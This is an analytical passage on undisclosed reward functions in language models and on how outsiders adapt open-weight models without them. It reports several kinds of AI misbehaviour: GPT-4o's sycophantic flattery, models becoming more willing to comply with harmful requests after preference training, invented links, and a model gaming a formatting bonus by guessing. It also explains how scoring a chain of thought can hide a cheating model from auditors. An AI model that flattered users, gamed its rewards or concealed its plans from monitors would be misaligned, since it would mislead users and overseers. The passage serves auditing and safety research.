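Researchers ran both answers in each Dolci preference pair through a sparse autoencoder and grouped related features. If a group was more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, they predicted that training would strengthen it. Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the changes after DPO (R² = 0.9). For behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%. The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate for other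 prompts.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* found pairs in which the preferred answer accepted a fictional excuse for a harmful request. In one example, the prompt described a fictional world without ethics and asked the model, playing a rogue AI, to find a dealer who could supply a certain substance. The preferred answer played along and the rejected one refused. The effect carried over to other prompts. After DPO, the model tried to describe an illegally converted handgun for a thriller, a request it had refused before. In the safety tests, DPO made all four models more likely to comply with harmful requests. It also made them less likely to refuse harmless ones, so part of the change was probably a general tendency to refuse less.

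Few people would have thought to test for some of the other findings. Goodfire describes a group of prompts asking for stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The preferred answers described the scene in vivid detail, and the trained model complied enthusiastically with such requests. After DPO, the model also praised users for nonsensical theories about physics, although its scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed. On sensitive subjects, it gave many more links, almost all of them invented.

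Knowing the cause of a behaviour didn't always let the team remove it. They could improve the refusal of harmful requests while keeping much of the gain in general ability. But of four narrower behaviours they tried to reduce, only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount, and some of those remained. Some of the strange stories also remained after the team filtered out matching preference pairs. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, which may explain why.

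Ai2 (2026) credits the result to its release of individual pairs, checkpoints and training recipes, which let Goodfire change one part and compare the outcome with an official model. Both organisations have an interest in this account, since Ai2 promotes open releases and Goodfire sells a platform based on these techniques. But the pairs are public, so anyone can look up the examples.

### GPT-4o and an added reward

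OpenAI provided one of the clearest public accounts of a reward going wrong in a deployed model. In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them excessively, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. Because GPT-4o is a closed model, outsiders could see only its behaviour, while OpenAI had the training record.

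In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreement. This reward and the other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

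This is a real case of a problem that reward coefficients can cause. The main reward could have stayed the same while its share of the total shrank. OpenAI's behaviour specification explicitly discouraged sycophancy throughout, so reading it would have given no hint of the change.

OpenAI's tests also missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well.

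OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It didn't publish the coefficients or an experiment retraining the model without the new reward, so its account is less well supported than Goodfire's retraining results. Still, outsiders could hardly have worked out the cause from the model's answers, because the model might equally have learned to flatter from flattering examples or from a reward model whose annotators liked praise. Among developers of open-weight models, MiniMax and DeepSeek have given briefer accounts of similar problems.

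### Reading reasoning that a judge may have scored

GPT-4o's flattery was visible in its answers. To find less visible faults, auditors often read the chain of thought, but what they can conclude from it depends on whether the developer scored that text during training, which developers often don't disclose.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a coding model cheats on tests. Assume a cheating model would mention its plan in 60% of its chains of thought if nobody had scored its reasoning in training, but in only 5% if a judge had marked down such remarks. The auditor reads the reasoning from ten independent tasks and finds no mention of cheating. If the reasoning wasn't scored, a cheating model would produce this result about once in 10,000 times (0.4^10), so the auditor can be fairly confident that the model isn't cheating. If it was scored, a cheating model would produce this result about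 60% of the time (0.95^10), so the transcripts are very weak evidence. An auditor who doesn't know whether the reasoning was scored can't tell how much reassurance to take from them.

Finding a suspicious remark is more informative than finding none. If a model writes that it will cheat, even though training may have discouraged it from saying so, the remark deserves attention whatever the reward was. Text that a developer might have encouraged is weaker evidence. For example, R1's statements about Taiwan could reflect how it reached its answer, or its harmlessness reward could have scored such phrases highly.

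Even if a developer scored only the final answers, training a model to avoid certain statements in them may also make those statements rarer in its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. But if the developer disclosed that the judge read only the answers, outsiders could at least rule out the most direct pressure on the reasoning.

### Failures missing from the record

Published cases are a poor basis for estimating how often undisclosed rewards cause problems, because they include only failures that somebody noticed and wrote about. Users spotted GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was blatant. A reward that made a model slightly too confident about drug doses might never be reported. Anyone could have downloaded Dolci, but the groups of prompts behind the physics flattery and similar behaviours went unreported until Goodfire examined the data with a new method. These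 groups often made up only about 0.1% of the dataset.

The cases may also make the most open developers look worse than they are. Much of the detailed evidence concerns Ai2's models because Ai2 published the records researchers needed. DeepSeek's or Alibaba's preference data could contain as many strange examples or more, but nobody outside those companies can count them.

Developers' own testing is unlikely to fill the gap. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND paper, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They used four criteria for whether an evaluation suits the particular risks of open weights, which practices designed for closed models don't address. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The criteria concern evaluation,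 so a developer could meet them without publishing its reward. But where developers test less thoroughly, more of the faults that a reward introduced will reach users, and whether anyone reports them depends largely on luck and on how conspicuous they are.

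## Modifying a model without its reward

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can start training it further without the developer's reward function, whether to fix a fault or to adapt the model to their own work. How much the missing reward matters depends on whether they want to add a skill, change one behaviour or continue the developer's reinforcement learning.

Suppose a law firm trains a chat model on its case files. If the developer had published a runnable reward, the firm could score the old and new models' answers to the same general prompts. A lower average for the new model would suggest that it had drifted from what it was originally trained to do. Without the reward, the firm has to rely on public benchmarks. These test mathematics and instruction following well, but few would detect that the model had become less frank about uncertainty.

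Someone who wants longer answers from a model trained with a length penalty would ideally set the penalty's coefficient to zero and repeat the reinforcement learning with every other reward term unchanged. If the reward function is undisclosed, they have to train the model directly to give longer answers, which may also change behaviour that other reward terms had shaped.

Continuing the reinforcement learning, or repeating it on another base model, requires the most information, namely every term and coefficient of the reward function, and the prompts. The EU AI Act is little help, because the documents it requires developers to give downstream companies need not describe what the model was optimised for.

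### What further training erodes

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, measures the damage in a case much like the law firm's. The company trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents. The model's score on questions about those documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on IF-eval, a test of following checkable instructions, fell from 85% to 45%.

The usual remedy is to mix in some of the original training data, which Alibaba hasn't published. Thinking Machines made a substitute by having Qwen3-8B answer chat prompts from the public Tülu 3 data. With 30% chat data in the mix, IF-eval fell only to 79%, but the model learned less about the documents (36%). No proportion of chat data preserved the original IF-eval score. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, didn't preserve the score either,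 and the model learned less.

How much a model forgets depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their earlier ability than those trained by supervised fine-tuning.

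A smaller experiment helps explain the difference. The researchers trained a simple network to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and counted any even digit as a correct label for an even one. Many different sets of labels were therefore correct. Reinforcement learning tended towards the set closest to the network's existing answers, while supervised fine-tuning copied whatever labels it was given. The KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. When the researchers used the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

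Someone without the original reward can use this relationship, because measuring the divergence requires only the two models, their own prompts, and answers sampled from the released model. But for the language models, the divergence accounted for only 71% of the variation, and the benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following, so a small divergence on legal questions is weak evidence that the model still admits uncertainty elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

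Further training can also erode a model's safety behaviour. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions made them more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire found that training on the Dolci preference pairs had the same effect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, which the original model never did. An open-weight Qwen model showed a weaker form of the effect.

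*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited and lists 16 unsolved technical problems. Someone adapting a model can run public safety tests before and after training. A runnable harmlessness reward would also let them check the model against the developer's own standard, including in cases that no public test covers.

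### Starting again from the base model

Developers can avoid an unknown reward by going back to the base model and doing all the later training themselves. This requires a public base model, training data and a lot of computing power. Tülu 3 provides a complete recipe to reuse. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent one from Amazon, built on the base version of Zhipu's 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air.

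The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning on 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, which took about 13 days on 512 processors. Seven stages of reinforcement learning follow, beginning with mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and ending with a learned reward model. Chang and colleagues put the rewards that are easiest to exploit last so the model trains on them for less time.

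Rufus-Air scored higher than Zhipu's own chat version of the same base model on every benchmark Amazon reports except creative writing. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, it scored 65.6% against 50.6%. In creative writing, it won 53.0% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, while Zhipu's version won 60.3%. Amazon tested both models itself, and its team had newer public data to work with.

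The one loss was in creative writing, perhaps because quality there is a matter of taste and no program can supply the reward. But a single benchmark can't establish that Zhipu's unpublished preference reward made the difference. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the two models behave alike. People who restart training get a model whose rewards they know, but they lose whatever was good about the developer's model.

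Other companies' rewards still have some influence, because many of the public examples contain answers written by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 or Kimi K2. Later stages can also undo gains from earlier ones. The coding-agent stage raised the SWE-bench score from 65.6% to 67.8%, but the finished model scored 65.6% again.

### Borrowing a reward model

For the last stage, Chang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. Developers can use such a reward model on a released chat model as easily as on a restarted one. They need prompts but no new human judgments, though choosing the prompts proved difficult.

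Of the three public collections the team considered, HelpSteer3 looked the most promising, because Skywork separated its preferred and rejected answers by the widest margin, 6.7 points on average. But in training, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues think the prompts were too complex for Skywork to score reliably. HH-RLHF, an older collection with the narrowest margin (4.2 points), damaged coding and instruction following at first. It worked after the team removed the roughly one-third of examples that had empty or otherwise defective answers. A reward model's accuracy on existing pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well it will train a particular model.

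The final run raised the creative-writing win rate from 38.6% to 53.0%, about two-thirds of the way to Zhipu's result. The other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

#### Length and the missing zero

Answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. The team therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward for overlong answers with positive raw scores.

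Applying the length penalty only to positive scores makes the result depend on where zero lies, which a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't determine. If two over-long answers score 2 and −1, only the first gets the penalty. Adding 5 points to every score would leave the preferences unchanged, but both answers would then get the penalty. Anyone who combines a borrowed reward model with other terms therefore has to choose a zero as well as the coefficients.

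#### When the substitute stops tracking quality

Chang and colleagues warn that a higher Skywork score doesn't always mean a better answer, and long training makes this worse. At first, most of the increase in score comes from better answers. Later, when the easy improvements have run out, more of it comes from the reward model's mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let one large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained language models on the small ones. As a language model moved away from its starting point, its score from the large reward model followed roughly

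d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the start, and a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 3 and b is 1, the true score peaks when d is about 7.4 and falls back to its starting level when d is about 20. Nothing in the small reward model's own score, which generally keeps rising, marks the peak.

The developer has the same problem, but can check progress against its own annotators and private reward models. Someone else adapting the model can reserve a second public reward model for testing, or pay people to compare answers from several checkpoints. Both checks measure the preferences of the people who made them, and neither can show that the model has moved away from the original developer's aims.

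Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. Rufus-Air learned web search from a judge that compared its answers with known ones. The reward included a bonus for correctly formatted final answers until the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching. The judge also sometimes gave different marks to the same answer.

Standard GRPO amplifies that noise. It divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards within its group, so in a group of 16, a single answer that beats the rest by 0.1 is reinforced as strongly as one that beats them by 1. When the team removed this division, success on held-out questions ranged from 55.8% to 64.8% over the run, up from 49.7% to 58.7%.

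### Better scores from random rewards

A rising benchmark score does not prove that a substitute reward works. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1.

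A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the model. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) links the gains to contaminated test data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces them to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, using training problems that it describes as free of this contamination. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually clip each update, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one step. Under random rewards, the clipped updates mainly change how evenly the model spreads probability across answers. If training concentrates probability on answers the model already favours, and these are usually correct, accuracy can rise without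 useful feedback.

Both mechanisms may contribute. Shao and colleagues found that the rewards that worked for Qwen often did little for Llama and OLMo models, so the effect depends heavily on what the model learned earlier. Someone testing a substitute reward can use a run with random rewards as a control. In the Qwen experiment, the correct reward beat the random one by only 7.7 points, and that difference is a much better estimate of what the correct feedback contributed than the full 29.1-point gain. Testing on problems written after the model's release, and on a second family of models, would also help.

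### Keeping close to the released model

Someone adapting a released model can limit the damage from any new reward by adding a KL penalty, with the released model as the reference. This requires only the weights and the new reward, and it preserves part of the old reward's effect without anyone needing to know what that reward was.

Call the new reward s and the strength of the new penalty β′. By the same derivation as before, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

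π_released(y|x) · exp( s(x, y) / β′ )

Answers that get the same new reward therefore keep the relative probability that the developer's training gave them. If a new reward for citing sources scores a frank answer and an evasive one equally, the model's odds of giving one rather than the other don't change. This holds even if the developer's own training never reached its optimum.

Adding a term is therefore much easier than removing one. Suppose the old reward took 0.5 points off long answers and the developer trained with β at 0.1. The penalty then contributes −5 to the exponent, and cancelling it with β′ at 0.5 requires a bonus of 2.5 points. If the developer had used a β of 0.05, the bonus would have to be 5 points. An outsider who knows neither the size of the penalty nor β has to raise the bonus until the answers look right, and may overcorrect on some kinds of prompt and undercorrect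 on others.

The guarantee also covers only the prompts used in the new training, and real runs don't reach the optimum. The penalty applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones, so strengthening it to reduce forgetting also slows learning. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't make the substitute reward any more accurate.

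Chang and colleagues used a small penalty (β = 0.001) in the web-search stage, with the model from the start of that stage as the reference. The model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability, rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty, but only to 0.94 with it. This is evidence of steadier training, though the team didn't test whether the penalty preserved earlier behaviour.

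### Using the released model as a teacher

The released model can also repair damage after it has happened. Thinking Machines had taught Qwen3-8B about its documents, at some cost to instruction following. It then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher, in a method called on-policy distillation. The retrained model, the student, writes answers to chat prompts, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. The reward for a token is

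log π_teacher − log π_student

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero. The student learns from its own answers, including mistakes that the teacher would never have made and so could not have demonstrated. The prompts came from Tülu 3 and were unrelated to the documents.

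| Model | Questions about the documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| After distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

The student recovered most of its instruction following and lost none of the new knowledge. Alibaba had used reinforcement learning to help produce the instruction following, but Thinking Machines did this without Alibaba's rewards. The method also has an advantage over fine-tuning on the original model's answers. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, its IF-eval score fell at every practical learning rate. A likely reason is that after the first few updates, the stored answers no longer match what the changed model would write.

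Developers who have the original rewards also use this approach. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Zhipu dealt with forgetting between GLM-5's stages of reinforcement learning in a similar way. Zhipu had all the rewards and could have trained on the old ones again, so its choice suggests that an earlier model is often a more convenient record of what training achieved.

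Distillation might even help someone reproduce the effects of an unknown training recipe in another base model. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then distilled it back into the original base model. The student matched the teacher with 50 to 100 times less computation than the original training, but the two shared the same base. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the method works only if the student and teacher have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher offers something the student hasn't already learned. Comparing probabilities token by token is also awkward if the models divide text into tokens differently.

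Thinking Machines calls this kind of reward "unhackable" because the student can score well only by writing what the teacher would probably write. This protects against the student exploiting a flawed reward model, but the student learns the teacher's faults along with its strengths. To change one behaviour and keep the rest, someone adapting the model would have to leave the relevant prompts out of the distillation, then check that similar prompts hadn't restored the old behaviour. The published test of what the student recovered was IF-eval, so it is unknown whether the student also recovered subtler traits, such as admitting uncertainty.

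Distillation can also change a model if a suitable teacher exists. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports an initial experiment with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in which a student picked up its teacher's shorter reasoning and kept its performance, with no reward for the task itself. The set-up may need adjusting for each student and task, since *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* finds that no single configuration suits them all.

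### Adding weight differences

Some adapters skip training altogether and do arithmetic on the weights. They subtract the base model's parameters from the released chat model's, which leaves the total change made by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They then add that change, usually multiplied by a factor λ, to another model with the same architecture:

W_new = W_other + λ · ( W_chat − W_base )

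In *Chat Vector* (2024), Huang and colleagues continued pretraining the base version of Llama 2 on Chinese text, then added the difference in weights between Meta's chat and base models. The resulting model could follow instructions in Chinese and refuse harmful requests. Building it did not require Meta's training recipe or its preference reward, which remained private.

One way to weaken a behaviour is to train a copy of the model to show it, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original. Ilharco and colleagues did this in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023), training GPT-2 on toxic comments. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little effect on the model's general ability to predict text.

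The method requires both endpoints, and the recipient must descend from the same base model, because weights at the same position in unrelated networks don't correspond. It also transfers the effects of all the training between the endpoints, so an adapter can't separate the effect of a length penalty from that of a harmlessness reward, or either one from that of supervised fine-tuning. The size of a weight change is a poor predictor of its effects. In the digit experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, three measures of that size accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, so the modified model needs full testing even when λ is small.

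### R1 1776

In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese government censorship. It is a good test of changing one behaviour without the original reward function, because several outside groups later examined the model.

Perplexity first had to find out what the model censored, without the labels behind DeepSeek's harmlessness reward, which it could have searched for political examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 topics that are censored in China, and Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to recognise them. The classifier picked out 40,000 prompts, which Perplexity paired with curated answers for fine-tuning. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company as saying it collected these prompts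 from users.

Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776* describes two checks. Human annotators and language models judged whether the retrained model's responses to a multilingual set of more than 1,000 sensitive questions were evasive. The company also compared the model with R1 on mathematics and reasoning and found no loss in performance. The card reports no test of whether the new answers were accurate or of how the retraining affected other behaviour.

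In March 2025, a pseudonymous developer called xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests for criticism of the Chinese government. R1 1776 refused many of the requests written in Chinese, as BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reported. The developer guessed that the training hadn't generalised across languages.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter version with each weight stored in 16 bits and in 8 bits, which many users choose to save memory. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics, most of them political, that the 16-bit copy did not refuse. Perplexity had evaluated the 16-bit copy but was running the 8-bit one in its paid service. It fixed the problem by 8 April.

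The retraining may have changed some weights so slightly that rounding them to 8 bits undid the change, although Rager and colleagues didn't establish this. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a related effect, in which small updates were lost because the number format couldn't represent them. Whatever the cause, the retraining left the original refusals easy to bring back.

The most favourable result comes from *R1dacted* (2025), in which R1 1776 answered all 10,030 of the collected English prompts that the original R1 had censored. The researchers also got the original R1 to answer most of these prompts, and asked two OpenAI models which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original's answer 58% of the time and o3 chose it 63% of the time. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The percentages are rough because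 language models are fallible judges of Chinese history. Still, Perplexity's two checks couldn't have caught this kind of inaccuracy, since a fluent, direct answer would pass the test for evasion even if it were false.

A separate experiment in *R1dacted* shows how easily a narrow change can spread to other subjects. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples mixed with 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. It also began censoring other political subjects and sometimes skipped its reasoning on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. Its mathematics and science benchmark scores changed little, so someone who checked only those scores would have missed these side effects.

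### Which adapters need the original reward

Most people who adapt a released model can probably do without its original reward. A company that wants a model to know its documents, use its tools or solve problems that a program can check can measure success itself and use that measure as the new reward. It can keep the model close to the released version, and use that version as a teacher if some ability gets worse. The evidence is strongest for instruction following in a model of 8 billion parameters, and for mathematics, where a check that anyone can write replaces the original reward. Experiments with rebuilt rewards suggest that wholesale copying doesn't need the original reward either, since plain preference training on the released model's answers worked at least as well as using a rebuilt one.

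The original reward is less necessary for changing a single behaviour. Perplexity removed most of R1's political refusals without it, and the result was good enough for many users. But Perplexity had to rely on experts to guess what to target, and outsiders found problems with language, numerical precision and accuracy that its tests had missed. The reward and its labels would have helped most with finding the targets. They wouldn't have prevented the 8-bit failure, which only a test of the deployed copy could reveal.

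The substitutes for the developer's reward function are all inadequate for two tasks. People who modify a model can't confirm that it still meets the developer's original standard, because every available check measures something else. They also can't rerun the developer's training on an unrelated base model with one reward term changed, because a teacher model or a weight difference provides only the combined result of all the terms.

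| Option | What must be public | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on chosen examples | Released weights | R1 1776 answered all 10,030 English prompts in *R1dacted* | Spreads to other behaviour; some refusals returned in Chinese and at 8-bit precision |
| Restart from the base model | Base weights, training data, a recipe | Rufus-Air beat Zhipu's release on all but one benchmark (Chang and colleagues) | Expensive; discards the developer's preference training |
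| Open reward model | Reward-model weights, suitable prompts | Creative-writing win rate rose from 38.6% to 53.0% (Chang and colleagues) | Over-optimisation; noisy scores with no fixed zero |
| KL penalty towards the release | Released weights | Divergence predicts much of the forgetting (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Also preserves faults; covers only the training prompts |
| Released model as teacher | Released weights, general prompts | IF-eval recovered from 79% to 83% (Thinking Machines) | Restores unwanted behaviour too; untested on subtler traits |
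| Add weight differences | Base and released weights of the same family | Instruction following carried over to a Chinese Llama 2 | Transfers every stage at once; needs a shared base model |
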